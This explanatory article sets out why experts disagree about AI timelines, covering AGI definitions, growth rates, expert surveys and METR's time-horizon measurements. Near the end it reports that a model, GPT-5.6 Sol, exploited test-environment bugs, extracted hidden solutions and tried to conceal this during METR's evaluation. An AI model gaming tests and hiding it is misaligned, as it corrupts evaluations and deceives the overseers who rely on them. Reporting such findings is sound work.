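# Why AI experts disagree about how soon AI will transform society

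## What is being forecast, and the steps from better AI to social change

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that can do the work people do with their minds. Since about 2020 the field has centred on large models that learn from text, code and images, and that can now write software and answer scientific questions. Well-informed people differ by decades on how soon such systems will change society. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, put his middle estimate for full automation of remote work at 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the two men to mark the ends of the debate in *Broad Timelines* (2026).

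Amodei, however, was predicting when certain systems would exist, while Erdil was predicting when a large class of jobs would be automated. Forecasters call any such date a timeline, whether it refers to what AI can do or to its effects. Much of the apparent disagreement about AI comes from comparing timelines for different things, but some remains when the timelines are for the same thing.

### From a capable system to a changed society

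The forecast "AI will transform society by 2035" combines several claims. Developers build a system with some capability, meaning that it can do a kind of work in tests, whether or not anyone uses it for that work. The system may then speed up AI research, so that the next capability arrives sooner, or it may help only a little. Companies turn the system into products, which people and firms adopt. Adoption, which economists also call diffusion, means using the products regularly and rearranging work around them, not just buying them. Output, jobs and institutions then change enough for anyone to notice.

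*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reduces this sequence to three dates: when a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when widely used products and workflows incorporate it; and when it begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets or national security. AI researchers usually forecast the first date and economists the third. So a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

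Suppose Ana and Ben both expect AGI in 2032, but Ana thinks the economy will need three years to put it to use and Ben thinks it will need thirty. Ana therefore expects a transformed society in 2035, and Ben expects one in 2062. They would give the same answer in a survey that asked when AGI will arrive. No test of an AI system could settle their disagreement, because it is about how quickly hospitals, payroll departments and building permits will change.

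Suppose Carla expects AGI in 2030 and allows twenty years for adoption. Dev expects AGI in 2045 but allows only five years, because firms will by then have spent years reorganising around weaker systems. Both forecast that AI will transform society by 2050, but they disagree by fifteen years about when AGI will arrive, and by the end of 2031 one of them will look badly wrong about that.

Economists sometimes separate the steps on purpose. For a conference at Stanford in September 2025, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek told contributors to assume something like Amodei's country of geniuses and work out what would follow (*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*). One contributor, Jones, found that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. Such work bears on Ana's dispute with Ben,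 but it isn't evidence that such AI will be built, because the contributors assumed it.

Adding a number of years for adoption to a date for AGI can mislead. Firms adopt systems that fall well short of AGI, so some effects come before it. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI would help with its own deployment, in which case Ben's thirty years depend on how good the AI of 2032 is.

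Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, have a deeper objection to the tidy sequence. They regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They argue that no laboratory could finish it alone, because building it requires a feedback loop with the real world. If so, some adoption would come before the capability, and Ana and Ben could not agree on 2032 without first agreeing on a good deal about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor explain this view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), which they wrote with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply.

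### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary widely. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Common Ground* uses "strong AGI" to mean roughly "humans in the cloud", systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors measure AGI as a score across ten domains of human cognition. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57%. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that the best systems at the time already qualified as AGI.

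The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition of AGI that is easier to check. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at a running cost of no more than five times that of human labour. The conditions on sale and price already belong to the product step, so a laboratory system that met only the other conditions would not count as AGI.

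The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by more than half a century. In a 2023 survey, the organisers asked AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (high-level machine intelligence), and when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines to do it better and more cheaply (full automation of labour). *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the middle estimates as 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations.

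Sarma and colleagues, who give 2116 for occupations, explain the gap by saying that fully automating labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models drafted most of their report, which they then checked.) The survey's wording does not support this explanation, since both questions are about what machines could do. An occupation is also more or less a set of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should outperform them at every occupation. The gap of sixty-odd years therefore seems unlikely to reflect a considered view. More likely, respondents imagined different things when they read "tasks" and "occupations".

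### What counts as a transformation

The word "transform" is even looser. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now known as Coefficient Giving, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most people who met this definition took it to mean something much smaller, according to his colleague Muehlhauser in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. He blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did as a result of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two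 world wars.

Transformative effects in this strict sense are changes to the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many writers mean less. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort the usages into three levels, all of which involve change that nobody could practically reverse:

- Narrowly transformative AI would remake one domain, as nuclear weapons remade warfare.
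- Transformative AI would reach most important parts of life, as electricity did. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use and that changes how they work.
- Radically transformative AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution.

They also think that AI could reach the radical level without fully human-level intelligence, perhaps as a collection of separate services that together do most jobs. A forecaster can therefore expect a change as large as the industrial revolution without having a date for AGI.

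The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to place AI on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Its levels include technologies of the decade (credit cards), the century (electricity), the millennium (agriculture) and the epoch (the rise of humans). Each level covers a wide range of impacts. The panel's first report, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), gives both the printing press and the Industrial Revolution as examples for the millennium, yet on Muehlhauser's charts nothing else in recorded history comes close to the Industrial Revolution.

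Broad wording can also produce shallow agreement. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both accept that AI will be at least as important as the internet. But *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to follow roughly the path of earlier general-purpose technologies, while *AI 2027* expects it to move very quickly beyond the internet's level of importance and become more important than any technology ever developed.

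### Growth rates and what they mean

Explosive growth is the most precise of the standards. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it as annual world output, adjusted for inflation, exceeding 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes rapid growth that is only a recovery from a crash. Growth of 30% is about ten times the usual annual rate in rich economies.

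Doubling times make such rates easier to picture. An economy that grows at a rate *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or about 35 years at 2%, 7 years at 10% and just over two and a half years at 30%. The duration of growth matters as much as the rate. Over 35 years, 10% annual growth would multiply output by 28, and 30% would multiply it by nearly ten thousand.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists several published expectations about AI as growth rates. The table applies the doubling formula to each rate and shows the result of ten years' growth at that rate.

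| Scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 2.07% | 34 years | 123 |
| AI adds 0.12 points | 2.19% | 32 years | 124 |
| AI adds 0.68 points | 2.74% | 26 years | 131 |
| AI replaces labour | 18% | 4.2 years | 523 |
| Intelligence explosion | 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |

The growth rates would start at different times and last for different periods. The extra 0.68 points apply for only ten years, growth climbs to 18% over two decades, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30% scenario reaches its full rate in 2028. The scenarios still differ widely. After ten years, the most cautious one leaves the world about 1% richer than the trend would have, a difference that ordinary noise in the statistics could easily hide.

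Some economists forecast total factor productivity (TFP) instead of output. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is the usual measure of technical progress. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard formula, $Y = A L^{0.7} K^{0.3}$, in which *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *A* is TFP. If labour grows by 1%, capital by 3% and output by 2.6% in a year, labour accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the output growth (0.7 × 1) and capital for 0.9 (0.3 × 3). The remaining 1 point is TFP growth.

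If an AI system can do a worker's job, building more systems adds to *L*, and Erdil and Besiroglu show that output could then grow explosively even if *A* stays constant. A forecast of small TFP gains therefore does not by itself rule out large gains in output.

Neither measure captures everything people mean by a changed society. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists growth as one of nine challenges, along with others such as income distribution, decision-making power and human well-being. Output statistics also miss some of what AI provides, such as free digital services. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz examined this gap for the Stanford conference.

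### How to read a date

Serious forecasters usually spread their predictions over many years as a probability distribution, often with some probability that the event never happens. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known author of *AI 2027*, published a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Ord's summary, the most likely single year, the mode, was 2028, but Kokotajlo saw only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median, the date by which he thought the chance reached 50%, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

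The distribution is lopsided because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take a very long time, so the mode comes before the median. Kokotajlo's forecast of "2030" meant that AGI might arrive the year after he made it, and that there was a one-in-ten chance it would take more than about 25 years. Someone who hears only "2030" will probably imagine a range of a year or so on either side.

Journalists have mixed up the two kinds of year. Several newspapers reported around the start of 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. As the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains, they had set an old mode, 2027, against newer figures based on medians. His median had indeed moved later, from 2028 when the scenario came out to the end of 2030. (He and his colleagues updated their forecasts again in April 2026.)

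A person with a wide distribution can also sincerely make statements that seem to come from opposing camps. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He can say both that AI might transform the world within a few years and that it is more likely to take ten or twenty.

Conditions attached to a median matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, but only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, to which they gave 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so their chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and their unconditional median falls some years later. (The sum is rough, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

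Group forecasts combine each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement between experts. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey, combining the questions on tasks and occupations, and recommends quoting two points on the forecast curve instead of the median year. At those points, the middle expert puts the chance that full automation is feasible at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. But a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

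## What experts currently forecast

In the autumn of 2026, published forecasts ranged from AGI in 2027 to AI replacing about 5% of human work within ten years. The table lists the main ones. Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, gave theirs in press interviews, which the Czech news site Centrum.cz compared in October 2026. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, collects the views of several sceptics. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"; Lee, 2026) compares the definitions that forecasters use. The joint statement comes from the group We Must Act Now, and China Daily reported its release in *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026). The two surveys are the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and a series of surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

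| Who | When | Forecast | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Benaich, *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI in 2027 | No definition |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder in 2028 | AI that does an AI company's coding in place of its staff |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12–18 months | Tasks; he later said he did not mean jobs |
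| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | Jobs |
| More than 200 economists and technologists | July 2026 | AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did | Capability and effects; no probabilities |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | 50% chance by 2042 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people |
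| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in 2050, if it comes before 2100 | AI that outperforms top-tenth professionals at non-physical work |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Quoted April 2026 | Most white-collar jobs "aren't going anywhere that soon" | Jobs; no date |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Cited April 2026 | Overcoming the limits of current AI will take fundamentally new ideas | Capability; no date |
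| Daron Acemoglu, economist | Repeated October 2026 | AI replaces about 5% of what people do within ten years | Work that AI actually takes over in the US |

### Forecasts by named people

Suleyman's forecast has the earliest deadline. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers within twelve to eighteen months (by February to August 2027). In June he said on a podcast that he did not mean AI would automate their jobs, since it can draft a contract or summarise evidence without making the lawyer redundant. On 6 October he shared Acemoglu's figure of 5%.

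Suleyman's October post doesn't necessarily mean that he has retreated from his earlier view or adopted Acemoglu's numbers. According to Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade*, he was introducing the first issue of *The Humanist Review*, a Microsoft AI magazine that included an essay by Acemoglu. Centrum.cz found no public admission from Suleyman that he had been wrong.

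Acemoglu reaches 5% by estimating that AI could technically affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that firms will use it for about a quarter of that work within ten years. His corresponding estimate for total factor productivity is a gain of roughly 0.55% over the decade (Lichtenberg 2026, in *Fortune*).

The 5% figure dates back to at least December 2024, when Mint's column *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda* included almost the same sentence as the October post. It has therefore not changed despite nearly two years of AI progress. Better systems wouldn't necessarily change the one-quarter figure, which depends on how fast firms reorganise. But the 20% is a claim about what AI can do, so one would expect it to rise as AI improves.

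The period covered by Amodei's forecast began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030. Even then, the forecast will be hard to score, because he said that AI *could* raise unemployment to 10–20% and gave no probability. If unemployment stays at 5%, he can fairly say he was describing a risk.

The July statement has the same weakness. Its signatories included more than a dozen Nobel laureates, the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They agreed that AI "may" become radically more powerful, that this "could" transform the economy over a much shorter time than the Industrial Revolution took, and that economists and policymakers must prepare now. Someone who gives such a transformation a 10% chance could sign that as sincerely as someone who gives it 90%. The statement is good evidence that prominent economists now take the possibility seriously. It isn't evidence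 that they expect it. (Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped to organise it, said his profession had changed notably but that he still saw "a big gap".)

Kokotajlo's 2028 forecast is for the automated coder, an earlier milestone than AGI, so it doesn't contradict the median of 2030 he gave for expert-level AI early in the year. In November the AI Futures Project published a further update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references. An intelligence explosion is a burst of very fast progress that begins once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more guarded. It cites "tentative extrapolations" in which AI automates months-long research projects by the middle of 2028, and says that full automation of AI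 research within the next few years deserves to be taken seriously.

Benaich's "AGI 2027" is the boldest forecast in the table and the least informative. He ends each year's *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's himself, which few forecasters do. But as Lee points out, he did not define the term here, so it is unclear what would count as AGI.

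The sceptics in the table mostly don't give dates. LeCun, Marcus and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argue that the present approach has limits which only new ideas will overcome, and that nobody can count on those ideas turning up. Many researchers evidently don't take this to mean that AGI is far away. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, and that another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have given both answers. The answers are compatible, because breakthroughs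 sometimes come quickly. The sample is small, though, and people who answer an online poll about AI may not be typical of the field.

### What the large surveys find

AI Impacts surveys the largest sample of AI researchers. For the latest round, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published in one of six leading venues in 2023, and kept 1,580 respondents after removing those it had invited by mistake. They gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines in terms of tasks, would arrive by 2042. The 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had put that date at 2047.

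The researchers answered in December 2024, 21 months before AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. Only about one in ten of those invited replied. The survey's organisers also suspect that it includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the six venues. If those people expect faster progress than academics do, as their employers' public statements suggest, a sample with more of them would have given an earlier date.

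Respondents again gave a far later date for occupations, though it moved from 2116 in the 2023 survey to 2098 a year later. The gap between the answers to the two questions shrank from 69 years to 56, and the organisers say they don't know why it is so large. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that each participant saw only one of the questions, so nobody had occasion to notice the conflict.

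The gap is also much narrower for the 10% dates than for the 50% dates. In the 2023 round, one group of researchers gave a 10% chance of machines mastering every task by 2027, and another gave a 10% chance of machines mastering every occupation by 2037. Those dates are ten years apart, while the two groups' 50% dates were 69 years apart. The 10% dates matter more to someone deciding how early to prepare, and the wording of the question affects them less.

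LEAP surveys a broader group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts who answered the second wave were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute put the same questions to 58 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, and to about a thousand members of the public.

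In Wave 8 of LEAP, in April and May 2026, panelists forecast whether and when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Experts gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Their overall forecast is therefore roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

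LEAP's date is eight years later than AI Impacts' date, or about fifteen years later without the assumption that AGI arrives this century. This is odd, because LEAP's panelists should have given the earlier date. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, and required machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's definition is looser on both points. LEAP's panelists also answered sixteen months later, after much further progress.

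Some of this difference may come from LEAP's remaining conditions, which require that the system be on sale and that most panelists agree it qualifies. But the more likely reason is that the two surveys asked different kinds of experts. Fewer than a quarter of LEAP's experts in the second wave were computer scientists, while AI Impacts surveyed only people who had published AI research. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" therefore depends heavily on which experts were asked.

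Wave 8 also repeated a question from LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, about where AI will stand by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale of technologies, on which 8 is a technology of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of panelists who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. Most panelists stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that. The superforecasters' most common answer was a technology of the decade in the first wave and a technology of the century by the eighth.

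Experts in Wave 8 gave, on average, a 24% chance that AI will be a technology of the millennium by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will be a technology of the epoch. The combined 35% chance of something on the scale of agriculture or greater is well above the 20% chance they gave to AGI by 2039. They may think that AI can have such an effect without being AGI. Much of the difference could also arise because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. A minority of panelists with very high forecasts can pull up an average but not a median.

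For the nearer future, the panel forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The research organisation METR tracks it on software tasks. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. These dates may all be too late. Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters' predictions had been too late over the previous 18 months.

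The institute has run at least two waves since. Wave 9, which it describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies. Wave 10, in June and July 2026, covered AI's effects on health, wealth and happiness under slow and rapid progress. The median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 with rapid progress by 2030 and 85 with slow progress. Forecasters expected life satisfaction to stay about the same as now in either case.

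### How one survey question went wrong

LEAP's best-known number comes from its first wave, and the institute reported it wrongly for several weeks. In that wave, experts considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, plans a family holiday, and can control a household robot that makes coffee in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement also gave a 28% chance for the slow scenario.

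The survey asked panelists, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match? Their answers were forecasts of how the panel would vote, not of how likely each scenario was. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard compared this with an election. If a model predicts that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 90%, not 55%.

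The blogger titotal set out the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. Let *p* be the chance that a forecaster gives to rapid progress. Let *a* be the share of panelists who would vote "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and *b* the share who would vote "rapid" even if it had not. The share of "rapid" votes the forecaster should expect is then

$$s = p\,a + (1 - p)\,b$$

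Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. They expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to see it even if it doesn't (figures adapted from titotal). The share of the panel they should expect to report rapid progress is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, so that should be their answer even though they put the chance at 23%.

The formula can also be used to work out a forecaster's implied chance of rapid progress from their answer. If the same forecaster had answered 23%, that chance would be only about 4%. If another forecaster expected 60% of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and only 5% if it isn't, the same answer would imply a chance of about 33%. The published number is consistent with both probabilities, which lead to very different views of the next few years.

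Even this assumes that panelists worked out an expected share, which is the best answer under the squared-error scoring the institute uses. Under absolute-error scoring, the first forecaster should have answered 20%. Few panelists seem likely to have calculated an expected share in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, nearly all of it description of the scenarios, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had misread it. Nobody knows how many panelists simply wrote down how likely they thought rapid progress was, but if most did, the original 23% was about right by accident.

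The institute corrected the report at the start of December 2025, and it now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute's staff also defended the question, saying that they need questions they can score in order to learn who forecasts well. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points but thought the survey should have asked for the probability of rapid progress as well as the vote. That seems right, since nearly every reader wants to know the probability and asking for it would have taken one more line.

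Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes a great deal of progress, and panelists who expected AI to stall had no slower option. This may push answers toward faster progress by suggesting that capable household robots are the least one could expect. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put a reliable household robot in the middle of 2032, later than the slow scenario did. One of the report's authors replied that panelists knew to choose the nearest match, and that some had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The reply shows how much people disagree about current AI, but the choice of scenarios could still have influenced the answers. Measuring that effect would require giving a separate group a different version of the question.

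The wording of a question can change the answers enormously. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the same institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Wording probably affects forecasts of AGI less, because people find very small probabilities especially hard to judge. Still, a difference of five or ten years between two surveys with different wording does not mean much.

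### Speed of capability and speed of effect

Most of these positions fit on two axes: how soon highly capable AI will exist, and how quickly large effects will follow. The first axis corresponds to the first of the three dates in the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, and the second to the interval between the first and third dates.

Tawil sorts opinion about jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The "patient" expect AI to displace and complement labour gradually, over several decades or longer. The "excited" expect AI to create more opportunities for human work than it eliminates. Tawil traces their differences to two disputes, one about the pace of AI progress and the barriers to adoption, and one about how many new jobs AI will create. People can therefore be in the patient camp because they expect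 slow AI progress or because they expect slow adoption.

Amodei expects AI's capabilities to advance quickly and to affect society quickly. So does the economist Anton Korinek, who wrote, in support of the July statement, that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt and that AI may allow only a few years. Suleyman held the same view in February. In June he clarified that he expected slower effects than he had suggested, but he did not change his view of capability.

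Narayanan and Kapoor mainly expect AI's effects, rather than its capabilities, to develop slowly. They accept that capability rose rapidly over nearly two years, but found that reliability improved only modestly, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. LeCun, Marcus and Sutton expect capability to take longer because they think current systems have limits that only a new idea will overcome. Their argument does not establish how fast firms would adopt a system that overcame these limits, so a person could agree with them and still expect abrupt change once somebody finds that idea. Acemoglu expects both capability and its effects to develop slowly. Even if firms used AI for everything he thinks it can do, it would affect only a fifth of the work.

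LEAP's experts are harder to place, because the panel's median forecast for AGI is late, but Wave 10 asked them to assume rapid progress. Even under that assumption, the middle of the panel expects fairly slow effects. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050, twenty years after AI reaches remarkable ability in the scenario. That is a big increase from about 2% in recent decades, but far from explosive growth. The same expert gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more.

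The remaining combination is modest AI with quick and large effects. Few of the people above expect this, but it isn't absurd. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one employee to watch them, so that simple technology eliminates three jobs. If firms found many similar uses for AI, employment could change quickly without any further advance in capability.

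Neither axis captures the excited camp's dispute, which is about the direction of the effects. Someone can expect AI to arrive soon and spread fast and also expect plenty of new jobs, as richer customers spend more on work they prefer people to do. Amodei agrees about the speed, but he told an interviewer that he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the ones AI removes.

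## Whether the growth in AI capability will continue and carry over to real work

Much of the case for short timelines rests on METR's chart of AI's time horizon on software tasks, which has grown exponentially since 2019. If it keeps growing at anything like the recent rate, AI systems will complete month-long projects in 2027 or 2028. The argument could fail if the growth slows or if success on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to ordinary work.

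### How METR measures a time horizon

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it pays skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR defines the length as the average (geometric mean) time of those who succeed. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. An AI system then attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions, and software scores the results.

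METR then fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4<sup>1/*b*</sup>. A system with a small *b*, whose success falls slowly as tasks get longer, can therefore have a long 50% horizon and a short 80% one.

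The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people do.

The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March 2026, so its current values for the older models differ somewhat from those in the table.

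| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | METR's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
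| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to METR's chart) | At least 16 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours |

### From sixteen hours to a working month

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. On METR's larger set of tasks, the doubling time was also seven months for the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Forecasters who give more weight to the last few years choose a faster rate.

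A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. The next table counts forward from May 2026.

| Doubling time | Months needed | AI completes month-long tasks half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | Early 2027 |
| About 4 months | 14 | Mid-2027 |
| About 7 months | 24 | Spring 2028 |

The starting value is a lower bound because only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, too few to measure Mythos Preview accurately. If the true horizon was 30 hours, every date in the table would be three to six months earlier. More capable models have also come out since.

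Other recent measurements are even less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR trusts neither figure. METR's David Rein wrote of the range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

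How long the tasks take people is uncertain too. People completed only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the length of the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for these estimates and for people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the task lengths as large as the usual difference in speed between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

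These errors matter less to the forecast than they seem to, because a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, which shifts the dates by three and a half to eight and a half months. The doubling time matters more, and it never changed by more than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. However, no one has tested whether METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could also make the doubling time wrong.

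All of ErnestScribbler's variations kept METR's tasks, but changing the tasks changes the rate. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on METR's old tasks and 89 days on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but the 89-day figure depends partly on which tasks it included.

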